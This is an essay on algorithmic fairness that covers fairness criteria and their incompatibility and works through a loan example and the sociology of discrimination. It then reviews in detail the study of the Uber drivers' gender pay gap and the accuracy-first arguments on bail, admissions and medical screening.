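# Algorithmic fairness and discrimination that originates in society

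## What it means to make a model fair, and where discrimination comes from

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions about people can leave some groups worse off than others. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to estimate what a person will do or need. Most remedies that computer scientists have proposed for unfair results change the model. But much of the inequality that affects a model's results starts in schools, neighbourhoods, households and laws, and researchers disagree about how much a better model can help.

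### From past cases to a decision

A bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan starts with records of past borrowers. Each record holds features X (income, credit history, existing debts) and an outcome Y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A learning algorithm searches the records for patterns that link the two and produces a function that turns a new applicant's features into a score R, an estimate of the probability that this person will repay. The bank then makes a decision, written Ŷ, by approving applicants who score above a threshold and refusing the rest.

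The threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs the bank. If both cost the same, the bank should approve anyone who is more likely than not to repay. But a bank loses far more on a default than it earns in interest, so the threshold should be higher. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, uses an example in which a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. The bank then breaks even on applicants whose chance of repaying is six in seven, or about 86 percent. In other settings, a person, such as a judge deciding on bail, weighs the score along with other factors.

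A sensitive attribute, written A, is a trait such as race or gender on which people commonly base discrimination. Deleting it from the data rarely prevents discrimination. *Classification* gives the example of web browsing. A visit to Pinterest makes it only slightly more likely that the visitor is a woman, but a browsing history contains many such weak signals, and together they predict gender well. If gender helps to predict the outcome, a model trained without it will reconstruct it from the other features.

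So researchers intervene in the model more actively, and they sort their methods by when the change happens.

Pre-processing changes the data before training. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) lists several methods, including weighting some records more than others, altering some recorded outcomes, and dropping or transforming features. Any standard learning algorithm can then use the modified data, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes as the main advantage of pre-processing.

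In-processing changes how the model is trained. The designer may add a penalty for unequal results to the quantity that the algorithm minimises, or train a second model alongside the first to predict the sensitive attribute from the first model's predictions. Training then penalises the first model more heavily the more accurate the second is. These methods usually lose the least accuracy for a given gain in fairness. But they can take a lot of computing power and tend to suit only one kind of model, as *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) points out.

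Post-processing adjusts a trained model's outputs without changing the model, typically by setting a different threshold for each group. It takes little computation and works even on a purchased model whose workings the buyer cannot see. The usual objection is that it openly treats two people with the same score differently because of their group.

All of these are model-level interventions, which try to reduce unfairness by changing a model's training data, objective, inputs, outputs or thresholds, or the outcome it predicts. A bank can also change its interest rates or open branches in new places, and a government can change how it funds schools. These changes happen outside the model, even when they alter the data the model later learns from.

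### Three criteria that rarely hold together

Anyone who adjusts a model to make it fair needs to test whether the adjustment worked. Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical fairness criteria, which specify how predictions, outcomes and group membership should be related. *Classification* reduces them to three basic types.

Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. In symbols, where the upright bar means "given that" and a and b are any two groups:

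P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

This criterion is weak because it doesn't depend on who gets approved. A firm could select carefully in one group and at random in the other, and it would still pass as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. The people chosen at random would then do worse on average, and their group would acquire a bad record.

Equalized odds compares only people whose outcomes are the same. Among those who would repay, the approval rate must be equal across groups, and likewise among those who would default:

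P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced this criterion and a looser version, equal opportunity, which applies only to people who would repay. They also showed how to meet the first criterion by post-processing alone, using thresholds that differ by group and are sometimes partly random.

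Calibration concerns the score and not the decision. Of all the applicants with a score of 0.8, eighty percent should in fact repay, and this should hold within each group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a

Ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores, as long as group membership can be predicted from the features. *Classification* therefore treats calibration as a minor intervention.

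Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can satisfy both calibration and a version of equalized odds only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome being predicted. When base rates differ, demographic parity is incompatible with calibration, even if prediction is perfect. It is also incompatible with equalized odds for any yes-or-no outcome that the score helps to predict.

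The conflict arose in practice over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Angwin and colleagues objected that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues interpret the two sides as appealing to different fairness criteria.

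### Two hundred loan applicants

Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans. In the first group 60 would repay, and in the second 40 would. The second group's rate is lower only because its members went to worse schools and so ended up with lower and less steady earnings.

A perfect predictor approves loans for 60 of the 100 people in the first group and 40 of the 100 in the second. It approves everyone who would repay and nobody who would default, so it satisfies equalized odds. It violates demographic parity because the approval rates differ. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity, writing that a perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome".

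Suppose the bank still chooses parity and approves 50 applicants from each group, keeping the total at 100 loans. It now refuses ten people in the first group who would have repaid and approves ten in the second who will default. The approval rate among creditworthy applicants is 83 percent in the first group and 100 percent in the second, so the policy violates equalized odds. If a good loan earns one unit and a bad one costs six, the bank's profit falls from 100 units to 30. The bank could reach parity more cheaply by approving 40 applicants from each group. It would then earn 80 units, but it would turn away 20 creditworthy applicants from the first group and approve no additional applicants from the second.

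A more realistic model, which predicts imperfectly, might approve 90 percent of those who would repay and 10 percent of those who would default in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. The bank then lends to 58 people in the first group, of whom 54 repay (93 percent), and to 42 in the second, of whom 36 repay (86 percent). If a default loses six times what a repaid loan earns, the bank earns 30 units on the first group and nothing on the second. Approved applicants are no longer equally likely to repay in both groups, so the bank has a reason to treat them differently by group. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that scores create this incentive when they are not calibrated within groups.

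None of these policies changes the schooling. Each one takes the 60 and 40 as given and determines who gets a loan. If the schools stay as they are, the next applicants from the two groups will differ in the same way.

Equalized odds treats the "actual outcome", here repayment, as the measure of who deserves a loan. If repayment depends on unequal schooling, a bank can satisfy equalized odds and still perpetuate the inequality. *A broader view of discrimination*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes a similar case in hiring, where a model predicts job performance from education. Children of richer families get better schooling and become more skilled, so the model ranks them higher, and there is no error in the data to correct. Once every employer uses a model like this, the advantage passes from school to job and from parents to children.

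### Where the difference between groups begins

Sociologists have a scheme for classifying the sources of such differences. Pager and Shepherd (2008), in *The Sociology of Discrimination*, reviewed research on racial discrimination in American employment, housing, credit and consumer markets, and grouped its causes into those that operate through individuals, organisations and the structure of society. *A broader view of discrimination* adopts this division, and Lindemann (2026) still uses it in *The process of racial discrimination*, calling the levels micro, meso and macro.

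Interpersonal discrimination comes from the attitudes and conduct of individuals. In one experiment that Pager and Shepherd describe, researchers mailed equivalent résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and varied only the names. Résumés with names common among white Americans got 50 percent more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans.

Organizational discrimination comes from the rules and practices of one organization, and it can occur even when no manager there is prejudiced. Many firms recruit through their employees' acquaintances, who are mostly of the same race as the employees. A study in the same review found that in predominantly white firms this practice reduced the probability of a Black hire by nearly 75 percent compared with newspaper advertisements, after controlling for segregation, city and firm size.

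Structural discrimination comes from how a society is organised. Local property taxes fund American public schools, so schools in poor districts have less money, and they also tend to have less experienced teachers. According to figures from 2005 cited by Pager and Shepherd, more than 60 percent of Black and Latino students attended high-poverty schools, compared with 18 percent of white students. Small and Pager (2020), in *Sociological Perspectives on Racial Discrimination*, add that past discrimination can still have effects through laws and organisations even if no one now decides to discriminate.

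The level at which discrimination arises matters in practice. A single firm can stop relying on referrals, but no single school or bank is responsible for well-qualified teachers preferring to work in wealthy districts.

Discrimination at every level can be direct or indirect. Direct discrimination refers to the sensitive attribute, as a law against same-sex marriage does. Indirect discrimination disadvantages a group without referring to it. *A broader view of discrimination* reasonably treats the two as ends of a spectrum. For example, an employer who makes no provision for disabled staff may have no rule that mentions disability, yet the chapter places this case towards the direct end.

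*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) illustrates indirect discrimination with the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school diploma of any employee who wanted to transfer between jobs. This rule shut out Black employees who could do the work but lacked a diploma partly because of discrimination in secondary schooling. The Court found the rule discriminatory because having a diploma had no bearing on whether a person could do the jobs.

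*Griggs* resembles the loan example, but one difference affects how much can be fixed by changing a model. The diploma in *Griggs* was a misleading signal. The excluded workers were as able as the others, so the company could correct the problem by dropping the requirement, and the designers of a model that made the same mistake could remove the diploma from its inputs. In the loan example, schooling changed the outcome itself. Members of the second group really are less likely to repay, so there is no faulty input to remove.

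Bohren and colleagues conclude that anyone who measures discrimination must first say in what respect the people being compared are equally qualified. Among applicants who are equally likely to repay, the perfect predictor treats the two groups identically, but among people who were equally able when they started school, members of the second group are a third less likely to get a loan (if the groups were alike at that age). Both comparisons use the same data, and the results differ because of the choice of how far back to look. The same choice arises in interpreting the 7 percent gap in hourly earnings between men and women who drive for Uber, under a pay formula that ignored gender.

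Defenders of model-level intervention argue that changing a model can help address discrimination that began outside it. They point out that the model is the part a bank or an employer controls, and that changing it can move loans and jobs towards a disadvantaged group before anyone has settled why the group fell behind. Critics argue that a model's statistics cannot show whether a gap is unjust or who produced it, because different societies can generate identical data. They hold that an account of fairness has to begin with the society and the people who could change it.

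## What the study of Uber drivers' pay found

Uber's app matches passengers with drivers who use their own cars and choose their own hours. In the mid-2010s, the company paid these drivers by a published formula, and nobody could negotiate a better rate. Neither the formula nor the algorithm that assigned trips used gender, yet men earned more per hour than women. Deleting gender from the formula was therefore not a possible way to close the gap.

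Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2018), in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, used Uber's records to work out where the gap came from. A January 2018 draft gives Uber as the affiliation of two of the five economists, Cody Cook and Jonathan Hall, and as one of three affiliations of a third, John List. The other two, Rebecca Diamond and Paul Oyer, were at Stanford. The paper later passed peer review, and the abstract of the published version, Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021), repeats the main results. The detailed figures below come from the June 2018 working paper.

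The records cover 1.87 million American drivers, 27.3 percent of them women, who made about 740 million trips in 196 cities between January 2015 and March 2017. Working hours include all the time a driver has the app on and is available for trips, including time spent waiting. Earnings are measured before subtracting fuel, wear on the car and Uber's fee. Men earned $21.28 an hour and women $20.04. Among drivers in the same city, the hourly gap was about 7 percent. Men earned 48 percent more per week, mainly because they drove 18 hours a week while women drove 13.

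The economists did their detailed analysis in Chicago, where they had hour-by-hour data on 120,223 drivers. The pay gap there is about 5 percent if every week of driving counts equally, and 3.6 percent if every hour does. Counting by the hour gives more weight to people who drive a lot, and they gain experience quickly whatever their gender. Cook and colleagues write that three factors entirely explain the 7 percent gap, but the gap they broke down was the 3.6 percent one in Chicago. They then repeated the analysis in five other cities.

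### The pay formula

For a standard trip in Chicago in 2017, a driver earned $1.70, plus $0.95 per mile and $0.20 per minute between pickup and drop-off. When passengers outnumbered available cars, Uber multiplied this amount by a "surge" factor. It also paid bonuses, which the economists call incentives, for example for completing a set number of trips in a week. It paid nothing for waiting or for the drive to the passenger. Hourly pay was therefore:

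hourly pay = 60 × [S × (1.70 + 0.95d + 0.20t) + I] / (w + k + t)

Here d is the trip's length in miles, t is its length in minutes, S is the surge factor, I is the bonus money per trip, w is the minutes spent waiting for a request, and k is the minutes spent driving to the passenger. Speed affects t and k, since a faster driver covers the same miles in fewer minutes.

Uber no longer uses this formula. It stopped tying a driver's pay directly to the passenger's fare in the summer of 2016, and in October 2017 it began to pay for unusually long drives to a pickup. The results describe how drivers fared under the rules of 2015 to 2017.

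Cook and colleagues report the average inputs for trips in Chicago in January and February 2017:

| Average per trip | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time (minutes) | 8.22 | 8.22 |
| Distance to the passenger (miles) | 0.485 | 0.500 |
| Trip distance (miles) | 5.035 | 4.875 |
| Speed (miles per hour) | 19.53 | 18.76 |
| Surge factor | 1.051 | 1.046 |
| Bonuses | $0.90 | $0.82 |

The economists do not put these averages back into the formula, but doing so gives an hourly figure for men and women. A man's average trip lasts 15.5 minutes and earns $1.70 + $4.78 + $3.09, or about $9.58. Surge raises that to $10.07 and bonuses to $10.97. Waiting, reaching the passenger and making the trip take 25.2 minutes, so he earns $26.14 an hour. The same steps for women give $10.70 in 25.4 minutes, or $25.27 an hour. The difference is 3.4 percent, close to the gap the economists measured.

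If the average man drove at the average woman's speed and nothing else changed, each trip would pay him 13 cents more, because he would collect the per-minute rate for longer. But he would also start on the next passenger 42 seconds later, and at his hourly rate that time is worth about 30 cents. His pay would fall to $25.74 an hour, closing 46 percent of the difference between men's and women's pay. Changing only his bonuses to match hers would close 23 percent, while changing trip distance alone would close 14 percent, surge 13 percent and distance to the passenger 6 percent.

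The dollar amounts are rough, because putting averages through a formula like this one does not reproduce average pay exactly. The actual payout per trip was lower, at $10.14 for men and $9.84 for women. The waiting time may already include the drive to the passenger, which would mean the calculation counts that drive twice. Without the double counting, men earn $27.78 and women $26.97, and the result for speed holds, with speed accounting for 49 percent of the difference.

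The figure for bonuses is more surprising, because nine cents is almost a third of the whole 30-cent difference in payout between men's and women's trips. Cook and colleagues thought bonuses unlikely to drive the gap because nine cents is small compared with a ten-dollar trip. In the January draft, they add that their results also hold for pay without bonuses.

### Dividing the gap into shares

The formula can't explain why men's trips were faster or longer, so the economists used regressions, which estimate how pay differs between men and women when other measured factors are held fixed. With only the calendar week held fixed, the gap was 3.56 percent. Also holding fixed the hour of the week and the part of the city reduced it to 2.20 percent. Adding experience, measured by the number of trips a driver had completed, reduced it to 0.85 percent. With speed added as well, women earned 0.18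 percent more than men, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The share of the gap attributed to each factor depends on the order of these steps. Adjusting for experience removes 61 percent of the gap if it is done first and 38 percent if it is done after adjusting for time and place. Experience overlaps with time and place because experienced drivers have learned where to drive.

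Cook and colleagues avoided this problem with a decomposition, a statistical division of a gap between groups into shares associated with measured factors. Their version comes from the economist Jonah Gelbach and has four steps:

1. Estimate the gap with no controls except the calendar week. In Chicago this is 3.56 percent.
2. Run one regression that includes every factor, and read off how much pay goes with each. For speed, driving 1 percent faster goes with about 0.45 percent more pay.
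3. Measure how far men and women differ on each factor, again controlling only for the week.
4. Multiply the difference in step 3 by the pay in step 2, and divide the result by the original gap.

Every factor's value comes from the same full regression, so the order no longer matters. The published coefficients imply that men drove about 3.7 percent faster than women. Multiplying 3.7 by 0.45 gives 1.7 percentage points of pay, or 48 percent of the gap.

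Experience accounts for a further 36 percent of the pay gap and location for 28 percent. The time of week accounts for minus 7 percent, so women's choice of hours slightly favoured them with the other factors held fixed. The shares add up to 105 percent because the full regression leaves a small gap in women's favour.

Men drove 2.2 percent faster than women with the same experience who drove in the same place at the same hour. Multiplied by 0.45, that difference yields about one percentage point of pay, or 28 percent of the pay gap. In a summary on Uber's website, Cook and colleagues write that the 2.2 percent difference explains half of the gap, and University of Chicago Magazine reported the same. But the 48 percent share for speed also includes the extra speed that men gained from driving where and when traffic moved faster. Both shares are correct, but 28 percent is the better measure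 of how much men gained by driving faster on the same roads. Even that share includes some differences in route.

Cook and colleagues warn that all these shares are correlations and shouldn't be interpreted as the effect that increasing speed or experience would have on the gap. The decomposition therefore doesn't predict what would happen if women drove faster. A driver's speed depends partly on traffic and the passenger's destination, and if many drivers changed their behaviour, waiting times and surge pricing would change as well.

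### Why men drove faster and had more experience

The economists argue that men drive faster because they prefer to, not because Uber rewards it. If drivers were responding to the reward, they should speed up as they learn how the formula works, yet drivers with more than 2,500 trips were only about 1 percent faster than beginners in the same places and hours. Men also drive faster when nobody pays them to. In a national household travel survey covering about 657,000 trips, men's average speed was roughly 5 percent higher after controlling for trip purpose, time of day, income, age and other factors. This is good evidence that the difference in speed did not start with Uber, though Uber's formula turned it into a difference in pay.

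Speed here means the distance of a trip divided by its duration, so a driver who takes the highway counts as faster even if they never break a speed limit. Driving faster might bring costs that gross pay leaves out, such as fines and accidents. Cook and colleagues estimate that men's running costs would have to be about 11 percent higher than women's to cancel the gap. They could not observe most of these costs, but the men's cars used less fuel per mile, which would make their fuel costs lower.

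Men and women learned equally fast from experience. Drivers who had completed more than 2,500 trips earned about 14 percent more per hour than those in their first 100. The pay formula did not reward seniority, but the experienced drivers had learned where to drive and which requests to turn down. Beginners earned about 11 percent less in hours when they rejected a request than in other hours at the same time and place, while the most experienced drivers earned about 4 percent less.

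Women had less experience because they drove fewer hours a week and left sooner. Within six months, 76.5 percent of women and 65.0 percent of men had stopped using the platform. If lower earners are more likely to leave, those who stay will appear to have learned more than they did. To check this, the economists compared each driver's earnings with that driver's own earlier earnings. The gain after 2,500 trips fell from 14 percent to about 9 percent, so roughly a third of the apparent learning reflects who stays, and the rest is actual learning.

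Experience also bears on an older debate about why women earn less. The economist Claudia Goldin argued in 2014 that the gap would shrink greatly, and might vanish, if firms stopped paying disproportionately for long hours and particular hours. Uber comes close to a test of this, because its basic formula pays the same for the fiftieth hour in a week as for the twentieth. Drivers who worked longer weeks earned more per hour, but this was because they had more experience. When the economists controlled for experience, measured by completed trips, the thirtieth hour of a week paid a few percent less than the first twenty. If this is true in other jobs, making hours more flexible will do less for women's pay than Goldin's argument suggests.

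### Where drivers live and where they work

The 28 percent for location covers any reason that men worked in better-paid parts of Chicago. To separate the reasons, Cook and colleagues ran a second decomposition for the city proper, where they had crime records. The initial gap there was 4.3 percent. They replaced the location of each trip with the driver's home neighbourhood and the crime rate and number of liquor licences in the pickup area. Home neighbourhood accounted for 20 percent of the gap, and crime and liquor licences together accounted for 29 percent.

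Drivers tend to work close to where they live, since a long drive to a busier district takes unpaid time and fuel. When the economists divided the city into 1,014 squares, the gender balance of the drivers living nearby explained 77 percent of the variation in how trips were split between male and female drivers. Neighbourhoods where more women lived tended to be less lucrative.

For crime and bars, the economists use the idea of a compensating differential, which is extra pay for less pleasant or more dangerous work. An ordinary employer might offer it to fill a night shift. On Uber it could arise without anyone planning it. If few drivers want to pick up drunk passengers late at night, cars become scarce near bars, the surge factor rises, and the drivers who do go there wait less. A driver who stays away loses that extra pay. If women are less safe in such places, Cook and colleagues write,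 "they pay for it through a compensating differential."

The evidence for this is weaker for crime than for bars. The paper's coefficients imply that 10 percent more crime in an area goes with only about 0.04 percent more pay, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while 10 percent more liquor licences goes with about 0.6 percent more pay. Almost all of the 29 percent must therefore come from bars. The economists give figures about ten times as large in their text, but the coefficients don't support them.

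Women made a larger share of trips in high-crime areas because more women drivers lived there. But among areas with a similar gender balance of resident drivers, women's share fell as crime rose. It also fell as the number of bars rose, whether or not the economists accounted for where drivers lived. These patterns fit the view that women avoided places they thought unsafe, but they don't establish how much pay women gave up by doing so. Bars also bring in many passengers, so a regression on the number of bars cannot separate the effect of high demand from that of drivers' reluctance. High pay would arguably soon attract more drivers if nothing kept them away, but distance from home could keep them away as well as fear could.

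### Riders' behaviour and other cities

Passengers see a driver's name and a small photograph after they request a trip, and can then cancel. If passengers cancelled on women more often, women would lose time and money even under a formula that treats everyone alike. Cook and colleagues therefore added cancellations by passengers and by drivers to the regression. The gap changed only from 3.56 to 3.55 percent, and the total cancellation rate was statistically the same for men and women. The January draft also reports that average passenger ratings did not differ by gender. Marginal Revolution's *The Uber Pay Gap* (2018) quotes a statement that there is "no evidence that outright discrimination, either by the app or by riders", drives the gap.

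These tests are good evidence against one form of interpersonal discrimination. They would not detect harassment by a passenger who completes the trip, or a driver changing her hours or quitting as a result. They also don't show whether a pay gap can be discriminatory without biased riders.

The results for the other cities are broadly similar but less clear-cut. The last four columns give each factor's share of the initial gap, and a minus sign in the third column means women earned more.

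| City | Initial gap (%) | Gap after all controls (%) | Speed (%) | Experience (%) | Location (%) | Time of week (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 3.56 | −0.18 | 48 | 36 | 28 | −7 |
| San Francisco | 9.80 | 1.65 | 43 | 42 | 2 | 0 |
| Boston | 5.20 | 0.52 | 42 | 38 | 15 | −3 |
| Houston | 3.27 | −1.45 | 99 | 41 | 17 | −9 |
| Detroit | 3.61 | 0.24 | 47 | 25 | 13 | 11 |
| Atlanta | 3.13 | −0.22 | 56 | 37 | 21 | 2 |

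Speed explains the largest share of the pay gap between men and women everywhere, and experience comes second. The same controls that bring the gap to roughly zero in Chicago leave men ahead in San Francisco and put women ahead in Houston. The remaining gap in San Francisco disappears when the economists leave out bonuses, and the reversal in Houston disappears when they control for trip distance, since men there seem to take the highway more often. Both explanations are plausible, but the economists added them after seeing the results. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the three factors matter than that they explain the whole gap.

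### What the economists concluded

Cook and colleagues conclude that the spread of gig work is unlikely to close the gap between men's and women's earnings. They argue that a gap can persist even without discrimination and with fully flexible work, because men and women differ in their preferences and constraints, and because women's time outside paid work has a "relatively high opportunity cost", meaning that women give up more when they spend an hour driving. List said on the podcast *Freakonomics Radio*, as quoted in University of Chicago Magazine, that women get less practice because they have more constraints, such as taking a child to school in the morning. He wanted policy makers to ease those constraints as far as possible.

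The study showed that women drove fewer hours than men and so gained less experience. It did not measure childcare or housework, so the economists' explanation for why women drove fewer hours is an interpretation.

Cook and colleagues also changed their wording. They attributed the choice of where to work to "preferences" in the 2018 abstract and to "preferences and constraints" in the 2021 abstract. The change matters less than it seems to, because they had already defined preferences in a footnote as the best choices a person can make given their constraints, and had noted that men and women may face different constraints. Under that definition, a woman who avoids a bar district is acting on a preference whether she fears assault or dislikes the noise.

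## The case for intervening in the model

To address the Uber gap, John List proposed that policy makers ease the constraints on women's time, which would leave the pay formula alone. Many economists and statisticians would take the same approach elsewhere. On this accuracy-first view, a model should predict the right outcome as accurately as possible, and other policies should deal with social inequality. People who favour offsetting think the model should also make up for injustice that applicants suffered before they applied for the loan or the job.

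### What a model adds and what it finds

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who helped prove that calibration conflicts with equalized odds, later defended the accuracy-first view with the economist Jens Ludwig and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) starts from the problem of deciding who is responsible for a gap between groups. Black Americans make up 15 percent of college-age young people but only 6 percent of students at top private universities. That gap points to barriers somewhere, but a court has to decide whether a particular defendant is responsible. The admissions office may have discriminated, or its decisions may have reflected differences that began in the schools.

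Their appendix offers a way to separate the two. Let f be the true outcome (say, whether a borrower would repay), g the outcome the designer chose to predict, h the best prediction of g that the collected inputs allow, and t the prediction the trained model actually makes. Let D stand for the difference between the average of the advantaged group and that of the disadvantaged group. Then:

D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

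The equation always holds because the terms on the right cancel, leaving only D(t). It is useful because each bracket corresponds to a human choice: the outcome, the inputs and the training procedure.

In the loan example, 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other would repay, so D(f) is 20 points. Suppose the bank's scores differ by 30 points. The bank trained its model to predict which applicants its staff used to approve, and the gap in approval rates was 26 points. It collected too little about each applicant, which raised the gap to 29, and careless training added one more point. The designers are responsible for ten of the 30 points, and better design could remove them. The other 20, which Kleinberg and colleagues call structural disadvantage, would remain in a perfect model.

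The name understates some organisations' responsibility. The same paper describes a firm whose hostile workplace makes its female employees less productive. If productivity at that firm is the true outcome, the formula counts the lost productivity as structural, although the firm caused it. The formula separates the disparity a model adds from the disparity that already existed, but it doesn't identify who caused the existing disparity.

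### Why a model is easier to check than a manager

Proving that a person discriminated is hard. Managers may lie about their reasons or not know them. Experiments with fictitious résumés show that employers as a whole favour white-sounding names, but they don't show that a particular employer rejected a particular applicant because of race. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court refused to overturn a death sentence on statistical evidence of this kind.

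Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a model makes discrimination easier to prove, even if nobody can read its code. An auditor can change one feature of an application and see whether the decision changes. The auditor can also retrain the model on the same data, and if the new version predicts much better, the firm trained the original badly, perhaps on purpose. Another test is to train the model on invented data in which Black applicants are more productive than white applicants. If the model still ranks white applicants higher, the training procedure is flawed.

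Correcting a model is also easier than correcting managers. A firm can run a revised model on last year's applicants and count how many decisions change, but it can hardly tell whether a bias course for its managers worked.

All this requires access, which companies often refuse. Kleinberg and colleagues concede this and want the law to make firms keep their training data and design choices for inspection. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. A model is also only one step in most decisions. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness in machine learning, points out that hiring also involves finding candidates, interviewing them and evaluating them later, and that a system that passes a fairness test isn't necessarily fair. But people make the decisions at those other steps, and they are harder to audit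 than a model, especially when the firm has kept records of how the model was built.

### What accuracy alone can do

A model can help disadvantaged groups without using a fairness criterion. New York judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial by estimating how likely each defendant is to miss court. Kleinberg and colleagues report a model that makes the same estimate from age, current charge and criminal record. In a simulation on five years of New York City cases, following the model would have cut the number of people in jail by 42 percent with no increase in missed court dates. Nearly nine in ten of those jailed were Black or Hispanic, so these groups would have gained the most.

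The 42 percent figure is an uncertain estimate because nobody knows whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come to court if released. The researchers call this the selective labels problem and say it has received too little study.

A model may also need to use the sensitive attribute to be accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated college admissions with survey data on 4,274 white and 469 Black students. When they held the share of admitted students who would later earn low grades at 14 percent, a model that ignored race admitted a class that was 7 percent Black, and a model that used race admitted one that was 19 percent Black. High school results predicted college grades differently in the two groups, so the race-blind model underrated many Black students who would have done well. The Black sample is small, but the same error can occur wherever predictors relate to outcomes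 differently across groups.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) discusses a diabetes model that ignores race and so underestimates the risk of Asian Americans. A doctor who uses it to screen everyone above a predicted risk of 1.5 percent is in effect screening Asian patients above an actual risk of 3 percent and white patients above 1 percent. The researchers accept that leaving race out can still be worthwhile, for example if race-specific scores encourage false beliefs about biology.

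### How equal error rates can hurt

Accuracy-first writers object most strongly to criteria such as equalized odds. An earlier paper also called *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) uses bail decisions in Broward County, Florida, to explain why. If detaining a defendant costs society c and preventing a violent crime is worth b, a court should detain anyone whose risk of committing one is at least c/b. For example, a society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime should set the threshold at 25 percent.

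In the Broward data, police rearrested 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants for violent offences. With a single risk threshold of 25 percent, the court would detain a larger share of Black defendants, including a larger share of those who would not have offended. Equalising that error rate with the least overall harm requires thresholds of 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (The paper prints these figures the other way round, but only this order equalises the rates and fits its discussion.) The court would then detain white defendants whose risk is too low to justify it and release Black defendants whose risk is high. If most violence happens within communities, those releases would harm Black residents.

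Economists call the underlying problem infra-marginality. Whether a court holds everyone to the same standard depends on how it treats people at the threshold for detention, but an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from it. The rate can therefore improve when treatment gets worse. Suppose 1,000 Black defendants would not commit a violent crime if released, and a court detains 300 of them, an error rate of 30 percent. Prosecutors then start charging Black residents with minor drug offences, and the court releases all 500 of the new defendants because their risk of violence is low. The error rate falls to 20 percent, although the court detained the same 300 people and 500 more were arrested.

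One objection is that arrest records may reflect where police patrol more than who commits crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that this is a serious flaw in data on drug arrests, but they cite evidence that arrests for violence match victims' descriptions of offenders fairly well. A second objection is that the higher rate of rearrest itself comes from discrimination. They accept this too, but reply that a risk estimate can be accurate whatever caused the risk.

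I find the bail example less convincing than their argument needs.

 The defendant bears the cost of detention while other people get the benefit, so calling both groups worse off depends on how much crime stays within each group. Medical screening avoids this difficulty, because the same patient bears the costs and gets the benefits. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, a recent defence of the accuracy-first view, use lung cancer scans. Doctors advise a scan for patients whose risk is above 2 percent, the point at which the expected benefit outweighs the cost, discomfort and false alarms. The figures come from participants in a large screening trial:

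| Group | Share above the 2% threshold | Threshold that equalises screening rates | Cancer patients missed at 2% | Threshold that equalises missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 2.0% | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 2.6% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 1.2% | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 35% | 1.2% | 28% | 1.3% |

Under equal screening rates, a Black patient with a 2.4 percent risk would miss a scan that is worth having, and an Asian patient with a 1.3 percent risk would get one that probably isn't. Nobody gains from this, because scans are not scarce. This is a strong argument against aiming for equal screening rates, if the risk estimates are accurate and a scan is worth about the same to everyone.

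Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that formal criteria also do badly in college admissions, where places are scarce and admitting one applicant means refusing another. They prove that, for a college that values both academic preparation and diversity, several popular criteria almost always produce a class that is less prepared and less diverse than one the college could have chosen by pursuing the two aims directly.

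### Leaving inequality to other policies

Part of the argument for dividing the labour is that a bank's analysts know who repaid, but not which applicants went to poor schools because of discrimination, how much that harmed them, or how much the public would pay to put it right. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend keeping the estimate of risk separate from the decision about what to do. A court can't decide whether to detain a defendant, release them or offer them support just from knowing that their risk of violence is 20 percent. If a designer adjusts the scores until error rates match, the judge no longer gets the best estimate of risk and can't see the policy choice built into the score.

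But dividing the labour between lenders and governments works only if governments do their part. If no government improves the schools, an accurate lender will keep refusing loans to people whose bad schooling left them less able to repay. *A broader view of discrimination* stresses that structural inequalities persist through the decisions of organisations. Accuracy-first writers can rightly answer that equal error rates are a poor remedy for this, but that doesn't settle whether a bank should accept lower profits to lend to more people from badly funded schools.

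### Predicting cost instead of illness

Accuracy is useful only if the model predicts the right thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows how much can depend on the choice of what to predict. The paper examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to pick patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million people a year.

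Outside researchers can rarely examine such a product, but here they had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records. The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

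The researchers found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 percent more than the 3.8 among white patients.

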